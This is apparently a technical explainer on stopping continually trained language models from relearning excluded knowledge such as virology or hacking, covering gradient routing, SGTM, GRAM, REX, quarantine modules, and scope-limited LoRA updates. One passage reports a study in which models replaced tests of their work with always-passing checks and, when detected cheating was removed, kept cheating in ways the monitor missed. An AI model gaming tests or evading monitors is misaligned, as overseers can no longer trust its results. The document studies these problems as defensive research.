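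However, the same improvement should have raised scores on other long programming tasks. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, the score rose only from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. The two tests have different scales, but it seems unlikely that better programming alone would more than double one score and raise the other by only about five points.

K3 is further evidence that coding skill isn't enough. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3's general scores are strong and offers a possible reason for the difference. A US official has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic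 blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking. If that is right, K3 could already program well but had seen few examples of hacking.

A more likely explanation for the 81% is that general practice taught the model to use security knowledge it already had. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, and the removal Maier describes covered only the later stages of training, so anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining was still there. Some security material may also have survived in the coding data, since bug reports and patches contain a lot of it. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these causes.

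An operator who filters only the update stream is in much the same position as Moonshot, because the base model has already learned about the excluded domain. Another training run from K3, without the general coding tasks or the security data but with the finance and office work, would help show what such a filter can achieve. If the model's hacking score stayed near 33%, coding practice must have driven most of the rise, and an operator could hold the skill down only by giving up some of the product's improvement at coding. If the score rose to about 80% anyway, the model must have needed only general practice at long tasks to use its old security knowledge, and even a perfect filter on later coding data would not have prevented the rise.

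## Sending unwanted knowledge to parameters that can be removed

Unwanted text that a filter misses can leave traces anywhere in the model's parameters. *Gradient routing* is an alternative to filtering in which the model trains on the text, but the training program limits which parameters the text can change. If unwanted text changes only a small, known group of parameters, the developer can delete that group later.

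The update formula used a single mask, M, for a whole batch. Gradient routing gives each item its own mask, chosen by the item's label:

new parameters = old parameters + sum over items of M(label) × Δ(item)

### The original method

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea. In a training step, the network makes a prediction in the forward pass, and the backward pass then traces the error back through the same connections to work out how each parameter should change. Gradient routing multiplies this error signal, at chosen connections, by a number that depends on the data. A one lets the signal through, a zero blocks it, and a negative number makes the parameters behind that connection worse at the example. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole network still takes part in the prediction.

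To remove a skill, Cloud and colleagues first add extra neurons to some of a network's layers. They then train the network from scratch. When the training text is unwanted, they weaken, block or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that most of the learning in those layers happens in the extra neurons. Finally, they delete the extra neurons and train the network briefly on wanted text to repair the damage.

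One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the data, were those that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When every unwanted story was labeled, plain filtering held up best against retraining on 64 of them. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, both before and after retraining. However, gradient routing made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

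Cloud and colleagues tested much cruder labels on a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on biology papers (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with 32 steps on general text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. After that, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology papers and 0.03 above it on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the measurement barely changed the biology figure, so the neurons had stored more than the words themselves.

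### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Suppose labelled virology text has already taught the removable neurons to recognize viruses. When an unlabelled virology article arrives, those neurons also activate and help predict its text. That leaves less error to correct, so the other neurons tend to learn less about viruses. Training on the article may also strengthen what the removable neurons already do.

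The researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in another model's internal activity, but the words most closely associated with that position afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Absorption works only if the removable neurons are active when the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with a design that sends each text through only one of two modules, and found no absorption in that design. Unlabelled stories about trees went through the module for ordinary stories, so that module had to learn to predict them by itself.

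### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In their Wikipedia experiment, it reserves 64 of the 4,096 hidden neurons in each layer, along with one of the 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The training program then treats text according to its label:

| Text | Removable parameters in the forward pass | Parameters the text can change |
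|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Switched on | Only the removable ones |
| Labelled as wanted | Set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | Switched on | All |

When training ends, the developer permanently sets the removable parameters to zero. The model has already been trained to work without them on the text labelled as wanted, so removing them should do less damage.

SGTM also places the mask differently. It computes the ordinary gradient for every parameter, then sets it to zero for parameters that the text isn't allowed to change. The original method blocks the error signal partway through the network, which distorts the updates to all earlier layers and still lets unwanted text change some parameters that the developer will keep. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model trained with the original method ended up about as good as a model trained on filtered data was 20% of the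 way through training.

To measure how much unwanted knowledge escapes into the permanent parameters, Shilov and colleagues returned to their bilingual children's stories, with Spanish as the unwanted language. They withheld the labels from some of the Spanish text and calculated:

leaked share = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

A 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish in its data. After its removable parameters were deleted, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leaked share, the ratio of the second count to the first, was therefore about 0.7%. For a filter the share is 100% by definition, because every token it misses trains the whole model. The share stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled.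 It was smaller in larger models, but the models tested ranged only from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The true share may be higher. Deleting parameters can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons but not in this one. They also withheld labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to keep missing the same kinds of text.

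It is also unclear how absorption works inside the network. Spanish text changed the removable parameters much more than English text did, as the theory predicts. But the permanent parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which is odd if they were learning almost no Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

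In the larger SGTM experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The unwanted subject was biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Each article got only one topic, so an article labelled as medicine could contain plenty of biology. The researchers labelled a random tenth of the non-biology text as wanted and treated the rest as unlabelled.

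The paper compares SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the results as computation penalties. A penalty of 5% means that an unfiltered model could have reached the same loss with 5% less computation, so a developer wants a high penalty on biology and a low one on other subjects.

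| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The models trained on filtered data have negative penalties on general topics because they spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects. The paper reports a 6% penalty on general topics for SGTM.

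Models treated with RMU, a method that erases knowledge after training, relearned biology in only 13 million tokens, while those trained with SGTM or the strict filter took 92 million. SGTM therefore made biology no harder to relearn than filtering did. Its advantage over filtering was that it was less affected by poor labels. It left less biology in the model than either filter, and it kept much of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed.

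Even the relearning comparison may slightly favor SGTM, because its model was a little worse at general topics from the start. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability was about the same as the SGTM model's. Biology knowledge then took about as long to restore in the SGTM model as in the weakly filtered one. The SGTM model's loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

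A developer with a perfect classifier would have little reason to use SGTM instead of filtering. When Shilov and colleagues varied the labelling errors in the Spanish experiment, filtering removed Spanish as well as SGTM did if the classifier caught all of it. SGTM had its biggest advantage over filtering when the classifier caught 40–80% of the Spanish.

### A module for each subject

SGTM reserves one group of parameters for everything unwanted. A later method, GRAM, has a separate module for each subject, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each layer keeps its large core block of neurons and gains several small blocks beside it:

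layer output = core output + sum of the outputs of the modules that are switched on

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The module is always updated, and the core is updated with a probability that the developer chooses. On general text, the core is on and always updated. A randomly chosen module is sometimes on too, so that the core learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can switch off any combination of modules.

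Roland and colleagues measure what remains with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training at which an ordinary model had the same loss ÷ the ordinary model's total training

A ratio of 1 on virology means the model is as good at virology as an ordinary, fully trained model. A ratio of 0.6 means it is as good as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training.

The main test of GRAM used an 800-million-parameter model and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data. GRAM came close to matching five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training compute. It also resisted retraining on half a million tokens from each removed subject much better than an unlearning method did. An adapter trained on a frozen, filtered model did about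 as well as GRAM in this test, where every label was correct.

GRAM removed knowledge more effectively than filtering or the adapters when half of the labels were missing. In a 400-million-parameter model, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both other methods. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. To get these results, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from about 10% of the size of an ordinary block to 1.25%, so an operator would probably have to tune the design for each product.

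Much of the 0.60 ratio reflects general skill with language rather than knowledge of the removed subjects. In a small test on children's stories, even models trained without any stories on the removed topics had a ratio of 0.78 on those topics. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio on removed subjects fell for both GRAM and filtering, presumably because larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge. Roland and colleagues trained the 2- and 5-billion-parameter models only once each.

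The story experiments varied the probability that unwanted text changes the core. Raising it from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and to 0.97 after a little retraining. The core becomes more capable by learning from the unwanted text, and it keeps what it learned after the module is removed.

Existing training software can also undermine the separation. To save memory, a training program often adds up the gradients from several small batches before updating any parameters. If those batches have different labels, the program can't separate their gradients afterwards. In a 200-million-parameter GRAM model, this let ordinary text dilute what the modules learned. Keeping the gradients separate raised the ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 on the specialist knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

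### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM have to be in place from the start of training. When a product is built on a general model, as Composer was, the unwanted knowledge is already spread through the model's parameters. In October, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) described REX, a method for moving some of this knowledge in mixture-of-experts models.

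REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model uses much more often for biology text than for general text. It weakens the originals, then continues training. During this training, biology text can change only the new experts. The model can't use the new experts on general text, so the original experts have to process it without them. REX also trains the router, which picks experts for each token, to send biology text to the new experts and general text to the others. The developer then deletes the new experts.

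Deletion by itself removed only some of the knowledge. Three models that had originally scored 79–83% on WMDP's biology questions still scored 63–70%, where guessing would give 25%. The new experts did hold some of this knowledge, because deleting the same number of original experts at random barely changed one model's score. But much of it was still in the original experts, or in parts of the model that REX never trains. Jin and colleagues therefore applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model, which lowered the scores to 30–34%.

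Adding the new experts back to the cleaned-up 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Deleting them lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by only 2.9 points.

The next experiment is the most relevant to a system that keeps learning. Jin and colleagues trained the models on another 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science sections removed. They deleted the new experts before this training in one version and after it in the other.

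| Model | Biology score before further training | After training without the experts | After training with the experts, then deleting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% |

Leaving the experts attached prevented 10 to 20 points of recovery. When the model can already handle biology through the experts, training is less likely to rebuild that ability in the permanent parameters. The training was ordinary, with no labels or masks, so the router must have done the sorting.

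However, the training data contained little biology, so most of the recovery was probably old knowledge that RMU had suppressed. The experiment is good evidence that an attached module can slow relearning, but much weaker evidence that the module would capture new facts from users. Even with the experts attached, the permanent parameters regained 8 to 25 points in one round of training.

### A quarantine module for an update stream

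An operator could try applying the same idea to live data by sending doubtful text to a *quarantine module* and periodically discarding it. Nobody has tested this on a deployed product. Roland and colleagues point out that their setting differs from continual learning because all of the data is available from the start, so the design below is an inference from their work and the other experiments.

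*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest precedent, though it concerns cheating rather than knowledge. The researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter model and added two small adapters, one to keep and one to throw away. During reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, a monitor flagged answers in which the model had replaced the test of its work with one that always passes. Flagged answers changed only the disposable adapter, while other answers changed both. With both adapters attached, the model cheated this way on up to 38% of puzzles, but it almost never cheated after the researchers deleted the disposable adapter.

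Experiments by Ward and colleagues also bear on the earlier guess that a model might learn to evade a filter in its own training loop. When they discarded every example of cheating that the monitor could detect in six toy tasks, the models kept cheating, almost entirely in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Routing gives the model no incentive to evade the monitor, because a flagged answer still earns its full reward.

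Quarantine improves on filtering only if doubtful text changes the permanent parameters as well as the module, with the module absorbing the unwanted part. Suppose doubtful text changes only the module, and permitted text trains the permanent parameters with the module switched off. Deleting the module then leaves those parameters exactly as they would have been if the operator had discarded the doubtful text.

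A cycle might therefore go like this:

1. Attach a module to the current model and train it on a vetted collection of text from the excluded domain.
2. Let new text that clearly belongs to the excluded domain change only the module.
3. Train the permanent parameters, with the module switched off, on a small sample of text that reviewers have checked.
4. Pass everything else through the whole model and let it change both parts.
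5. Delete the module, run the audit and the recovery test on what remains, and release it.

Most of the stream would fall under the fourth step, much as Shilov and colleagues left 90% of their non-biology text unlabelled.

In the earlier illustration, a filter with 98% recall missed 200 of 10,000 unwanted items a day, or 200,000 tokens. A classifier that caught only 80% of unwanted items but flagged far fewer useful ones would miss 2 million tokens a day. If 0.7% of that leaked into the permanent parameters, as in the Spanish experiment, they would learn about as much as from 14,000 unwanted tokens, or 7% of what the first filter missed. The product would also learn from more of its users' data. But the 0.7% comes from a very small model learning children's stories from scratch, so the real figure could be much worse.

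### How a quarantine could fail

Absorption helps only with text that passes through the module. If a reviewer wrongly approves a virology document for the third step, the document trains the permanent parameters directly. The Spanish experiment doesn't show how harmful such mistakes would be, because the English text used to train the model with the removable parameters switched off contained no Spanish.

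Mistakes in the fourth step are less serious if the missed text resembles the text the module has learned. A module trained on scientific papers might not absorb a user's plain-language account of the same procedure. Ward and colleagues warn that removal fails when what the disposable adapter learns from flagged examples doesn't carry over to unflagged ones. They also call their evidence for absorption weak, and in some exploratory tests they didn't find the clear difference in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

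Each time the operator discards the module, the new one starts with no knowledge of the excluded domain, and it can't absorb unwanted knowledge until it has been trained on some. The vetted collection in the first step is meant to provide that training, but it requires the operator to store dangerous text and repeatedly build a model that contains the knowledge in it. Someone who stole the training copy would get the excluded knowledge along with the product. Keeping the same module between cycles would save training but wouldn't reduce that risk.

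Removing the module will also remove some useful knowledge. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment is one sign of this. In Jin and colleagues' models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop in score when the researchers removed hazardous biology. Ward and colleagues note that a model may learn part of its real task in the disposable adapter. A coding assistant that lost its security module would probably get worse at secure programming, which customers want. Before deleting the module, an operator could check for such losses by testing the model with and without it.

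A quarantine is also harder to use in a loop like Composer's, which relies on data from the version of the model it is about to update. Users would talk to the model without the module, while most training would happen with the module attached. Ward and colleagues avoided this mismatch by letting the model practise with both adapters on. A company could do that in simulated tasks, but doing it with real users would give them access to the excluded knowledge. The design therefore fits training on recorded text better than reinforcement learning from live reactions.

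The hardest failure to prevent is slow change in the permanent parameters. Deleting the module doesn't remove what has already leaked into them, and each cycle starts from the parameters the last one left. At the rate in the illustration, the permanent model would take in the equivalent of 100,000 unwanted tokens in about a week, compared with half a day for the filter. That many tokens of concentrated medical text undid Glarou and Jaggi's document filter. Text scattered through a stream may teach much less, but the leak would continue as long as doubtful text can change the permanent parameters at all.

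## Freezing the original model and training a small addition

An operator could stop the leak from a quarantine module by freezing the permanent parameters. In the update formula, the mask M would be zero for every original parameter, and training would change only a small set of new ones, called an adapter. Many developers already train this way because it takes less memory.

### How an adapter works

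The best-known adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large grids of numbers, called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones, A and B. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), slightly simplified:

output = W × input + B × A × input

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has 16,777,216 parameters. At rank 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16, so together they have 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the number in W. *LoRA* (2021) reports a 10,000-fold reduction in trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B.

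Matrix A reduces the input to 16 numbers, and matrix B turns those numbers into a change in the output. Nothing in this design restricts the change to the subject of the training data. An adapter trained on medical questions is still active when the model processes a contract. Even though the original parameters are frozen, the adapter alters the output unless the 16 numbers happen to cancel out.

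Freezing the original model makes an update easy to undo. If the operator stores the adapter separately, removing it restores the original model exactly. But developers often merge the adapter by adding B × A to W, which makes the model faster to run. If later updates start from the merged model, each one freezes a different matrix, and the operator needs a saved copy to restore the original.

### Declaring where an update should act

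In November, *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measured how far such updates spread. Before training, the developer declares a region, a rule that picks out the inputs the update is meant to affect, such as all medical questions. The developer also publishes a hash of the rule, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the rule later. Without this step, a developer could wait for the results and then define the region to include whatever had changed.

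After training, the old and new models answer the same questions. The *out-of-scope change rate*, which Usama and Qadir call leakage, is the share of decisions outside the region that differ between the two models. *Containment* is the share of all changed decisions that fall inside the region. Neither measure requires knowing the correct answers.

The share of all decisions that change is a weighted average:

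φ = m × λ_in + (1 − m) × λ

Here m is the share of questions inside the region, λ_in is the share of decisions that change there, and λ is the out-of-scope change rate.

The main experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. A decision was the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. One update taught the models an office rule, to file science and technology news under business. News made up 8.9% of the questions, and the update changed 23.7% of Qwen's decisions on them:

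0.089 × 0.237 = 0.021

So 2.1% of all decisions would have changed even if the update had affected nothing else. A test that allowed only 1% of decisions to change would reject this update just for doing its job. In fact, the update also changed 21.8% of decisions outside the region:

0.021 + 0.911 × 0.218 = 0.220

It changed 22% of all decisions, and fewer than one in ten of the changed decisions were about news. The other updates in the table trained the models on 2,000 medical or 2,000 legal questions.

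| Model and update | Changed inside the region | Changed outside | Containment | Change in accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 |
| Qwen, news rule | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 |
| Llama, news rule | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 |

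Containment ranged from about 7% to 36% across repeated runs. Rounding errors explain little of this spread, because rerunning the unchanged models with a different batch size changed fewer than 1% of decisions.

For the medical and legal updates, average accuracy showed almost none of these changes. Qwen's medical update changed 7.7% of out-of-scope decisions from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled. It also replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers, which doesn't affect accuracy. An operator who tested only for a drop in average accuracy would have approved the update.

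The news rule did so much damage partly because the training data happened to always list business as option C and technology as option D. The models learned to favour the letter C, even on questions unrelated to news. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, the out-of-scope change rate fell to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama, and the loss of accuracy disappeared.

Another update taught the models 400 deliberately false facts. Every training answer was one the model would originally have rejected, and Qwen learned to avoid the answer it would otherwise have chosen, even on out-of-scope questions. It changed 98% of its out-of-scope decisions, and its accuracy there fell to 7.6%, well below chance.

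An operator can't easily predict from an update's subject which decisions outside that subject it will change. Usama and Qadir had a language model judge how closely each question matched the update's declared scope, and these judgments predicted the out-of-scope changes about as well as guessing. A short trial run of the update predicted them much better. The medical and legal updates mostly changed decisions on which the old model had been nearly undecided.

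Training all of Qwen's parameters with a very small step size changed fewer out-of-scope decisions than LoRA did (6.1% against 9.9% for the medical update), so freezing the original parameters wasn't what limited the spread. With larger steps, full training changed more of these decisions, up to 12.7%.

### How far the probabilities move

A model's answer changes only when its probabilities move far enough. *KL divergence* measures that movement:

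KL = sum over possible answers of p_old × ln(p_old ÷ p_new)

Suppose the old model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%. If an update moves these to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the model still chooses A. If the update moves them to 50% each, the divergence is 0.08 and the answers are tied, so any further shift toward B changes the choice. If the old model had been split 51% to 49%, a divergence of just 0.0002 would have produced the same tie.

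Usama and Qadir compared 256 trained versions of six models, covering LoRA, full training, reinforcement learning and other methods. The average KL divergence on out-of-scope questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the out-of-scope change rate. That isn't very surprising, since both measure the difference between the same two models on the same questions. KL divergence is useful because training can reduce it directly, whereas a count of changed answers provides no gradient. The developer can also measure it before the audit, and on a separate set of questions available during training, it predicted the audit result almost as well (0.92).

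### Anchoring to the old model

Usama and Qadir's remedy is to add this quantity to the training objective:

objective = loss on the new task + β × average KL divergence on anchor questions

The anchor questions are ordinary questions collected before the update. They don't need correct answers, because the target is the old model's output. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. Researchers have already used similar penalties to reduce forgetting.

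With β set to 1, Qwen's out-of-scope change rate fell from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical update, from 9.5% to 2.2% for the legal one and from 21.8% to 1.6% for the news rule. Llama's rates fell to 5.2%, 3.1% and 2.7%. Anchoring also cut the rate to about a quarter for the news rule with shuffled options, so it did more than correct the preference for the letter C.

Simpler remedies lost too much of the intended change or left too much spread. Scaling Qwen's and Llama's adapters down to a quarter of their strength still changed 4.4–7.5% of out-of-scope decisions and cut the success of the news rule from 83 points to 36–45. Penalizing KL divergence on the training questions, instead of on other questions, either allowed too much spread or, at a high setting, almost cancelled the news rule. This is understandable, since the training questions are the ones the model is supposed to change its answers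 to.

An operator can then test whether an update stayed within its region. A 5% certificate means that the test found an out-of-scope change rate of at most 5%. The test has at most a 5% chance of approving an update that exceeds this limit. For example, an update could pass if the test found no changes in 59 random out-of-scope questions, because the chance of that result would be just under 5% if the true rate were 5%.

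The actual test needs more questions, because some decisions do change and because the operator can check the results at any time and stop once they are good enough. An ordinary test is unsafe to use this way. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary confidence limit after every five questions, and it wrongly approved 33% of updates whose true rate was exactly at the allowed limit.

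Without anchoring, none of the LoRA updates received a 5% certificate. With anchoring, the medical, legal and news updates all received one on both models, after 200 to 1,750 questions. The results also held on a set of questions that the researchers had set aside until the end. Anchoring worked less well on a third model, Mistral-7B, which did not receive a certificate in most attempts.

Anchoring reduced the benefit of the medical update on Qwen, but not on Llama. On all 6,277 medical questions in the pool, ordinary training raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points, while anchored training raised it by 1.5 to 2.2. Llama gained 0.9 points from ordinary training and 1.2 to 1.5 from the anchored versions. A product that improves by small amounts in each update could lose a good part of its progress to anchoring.

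### Many updates and longer answers

Certificates weaken as updates accumulate, because their limits add up. Twenty updates certified at 5% each have a combined limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Composer would reach 20 updates in just over four days at its fastest pace. The real spread is usually smaller than the sum. After four consecutive anchored updates, Qwen differed from its original version on 4.3% of questions outside all the declared regions, and Llama on 5.8%. Without anchoring, the figures were 19.0% and 41.1%. An operator can get a tighter limit by comparing the latest model directly with the original.

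An average can also hide a complete change in a small subject. One anchored version of the false-facts update altered 5.3% of Qwen's out-of-scope decisions overall but about 90% of those on closely related facts. Usama and Qadir recommend separate certificates for important subjects. A developer who wants to keep a model narrow would need a certificate for the excluded domain.

The format of the anchor questions matters more than their subject. Multiple-choice questions from outside the original pool worked nearly as well as those from inside it, but general chat text hardly helped. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir used reinforcement learning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model school mathematics. The trained model changed only 3.4% of its out-of-scope multiple-choice decisions but gave substantially different answers to 36.3% of unrelated short-answer factual questions. Adding short-answer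 questions to the anchor set reduced this to 12.3%, still about twice the 5.9% that changed when the researchers reran the original model.

No certificate was possible for open-ended chat. Rerunning the unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's, according to a comparison by another language model. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which then changes the text that follows. Ordinary updates changed 40–51% of responses. Anchoring reduced this to 23–25% for Qwen and 28–36% for Llama. A tiny random change to the parameters altered about as many responses or somewhat fewer.

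Composer writes code and long explanations, so its output is much closer to chat than to a choice of letters. An operator could still certify some of its behaviour, such as which of several tools it calls, but Usama and Qadir didn't test this.

### Changed answers and new knowledge

Qwen's medical update changed nearly a tenth of its answers on other subjects, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model learned any law or history. Most of the changed answers were close decisions that a small change to the model could switch either way.

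A model could also learn something dangerous without failing the audit. If virology made up 0.1% of the audit questions, an update that changed every virology answer would raise the overall rate of changed answers by only about 0.1 percentage points. Anchoring on virology questions might hide the problem, because it trains the new model to repeat the old model's uninformed guesses. This may keep the answers the same without keeping the knowledge out of the parameters. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to repeat the recovery test on anchored models.

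A separate experiment suggests that a model can retain traces of facts it no longer uses. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 20 invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the model before teaching the next.

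The final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts when the training data repeated each fact in the same two formats, but 46% when the data expressed each fact in 24 different ways. The difference came mainly from how the researchers taught the later facts, which suggests that repetitive training disrupted what the model already knew more than varied training did.

In 54 cases, a model taught by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact. The models often answered with the newest fact instead. Yet a plain statement of the earlier fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned the fact. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the older facts, and a higher probability for one sentence is fairly weak evidence of knowledge. Still, if a model learns a fact from the excluded domain and later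 fails questions about it, the operator shouldn't assume that the fact is gone.

### A memory table inside the model

Some recent models also store what they learn in an *n-gram memory*, a table indexed by short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. The table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 320 million rows. At each token, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up 16 rows and adds their contents to its internal activity near the start of the network. An operator can freeze everything else and train only the rows that the new text uses.

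*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compared training only the memory with two uses of LoRA. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, starting with Northern Sami and ending with Amharic. One use of LoRA kept training a single shared adapter through all seven rounds, and the other trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the model.

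Wu measured internal drift as the size of the change in the model's activity on general mathematics and code problems, relative to the original activity.

| | Original model | Memory only | Shared adapter | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drift on mathematics | – | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Internal drift on code | – | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Mathematics problems solved (of 128) | 71 | 68 | 32 | 94 |
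| Code problems solved (of 64) | 51 | 55 | 52 | 55 |
| Accuracy on the seven languages | – | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |

With the memory alone, drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and then stayed about the same. With the shared adapter, it rose from 46% to 97% over the seven rounds.

However, drift was a poor guide to performance. The merged adapters changed the model's activity on mathematics by 64%, yet the model solved 23 more problems. Much of this gain probably came from how it presented its answers. The grading program couldn't find a final answer in 33 solutions, down from 56, while with the shared adapter that number rose to 96. The merged version did best on both the new languages and the general tests, so an operator who rejected every update with large internal drift would have discarded the best version.

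Unlike LoRA, the memory guarantees that the model processes a prompt exactly as before if the prompt uses none of the changed rows. Training on all seven languages changed only 0.21% of the rows. But which rows a prompt uses depends on its token sequences, not its subject. Every training example used the same chat formatting, for instance, so training on later languages changed rows that earlier ones depended on. The model's loss on earlier languages rose about as much with the memory as with the shared adapter, and twice as much as with merged adapters.

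The memory also learned difficult languages poorly. After training on Northern Sami, it produced 13 of 64 forms correctly, compared with 31 or 32 for the adapters. Wu still recommends storing all new knowledge in the memory, to protect the rest of the model from gradual damage. That seems premature, because the comparison used only one order of languages and one training run per method. The adapters also had 2.79 billion trainable parameters, while the memory used about 16 million for each language, so size may explain part of the difference.

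The memory's main advantage for a narrow system is that an operator can find the changed rows and reset them. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) made this easier by storing changes in a separate patch, which the operator can clear to restore the original model. The patch stayed stable over 35,000 consecutive writes, and later writes barely disturbed earlier ones. But the model had learned little that later writes could disturb, since it got slightly worse at the languages it was supposed to learn. Internal drift on general inputs also rose to 33%. At the layer where the memory enters the network, only eight rows tied to the format of the examples accounted for most of the drift on mathematics problems.

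### Learning with every weight frozen

The most restrictive option is to freeze all the parameters and add no adapter or trainable memory table. The system can still learn by saving text, such as notes on past tasks or improved instructions, and adding the relevant parts to later prompts.

This makes it much easier to keep the system narrow, because the parameters never change. Training can't bring back erased knowledge, and recovering the excluded domain can't become easier as the product improves. The developer's original recovery test stays valid until someone finds a better way to retrain the model. The saved text still needs a filter, because even a model trained on filtered data can use knowledge supplied in its prompt.

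Saved text can work well for company rules and procedures. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested AI agents on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The ordinary agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept no memory between attempts. Another version wrote a short rule after each attempt and could look up its rules later. With the open-weight model Mistral Large, the rule-writing version succeeded 1.6 times as often as the ordinary agent over four attempts at each task when it was told only whether it had passed or failed. When it also received the correct actions after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the ordinary agent never solved.

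Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. Their agents repeated the same tasks, so the larger gain may come mostly from remembering each task's solution. An agent facing new customers would probably gain less.

Single facts also seem easier to supply in a prompt than to train into a model. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), one training step on a new fact did not improve the model's recall of it. When O'Neill and colleagues put a fact in the prompt, their original model answered 91% of questions acceptably, compared with 46% after training, although they graded the prompted answers more leniently.

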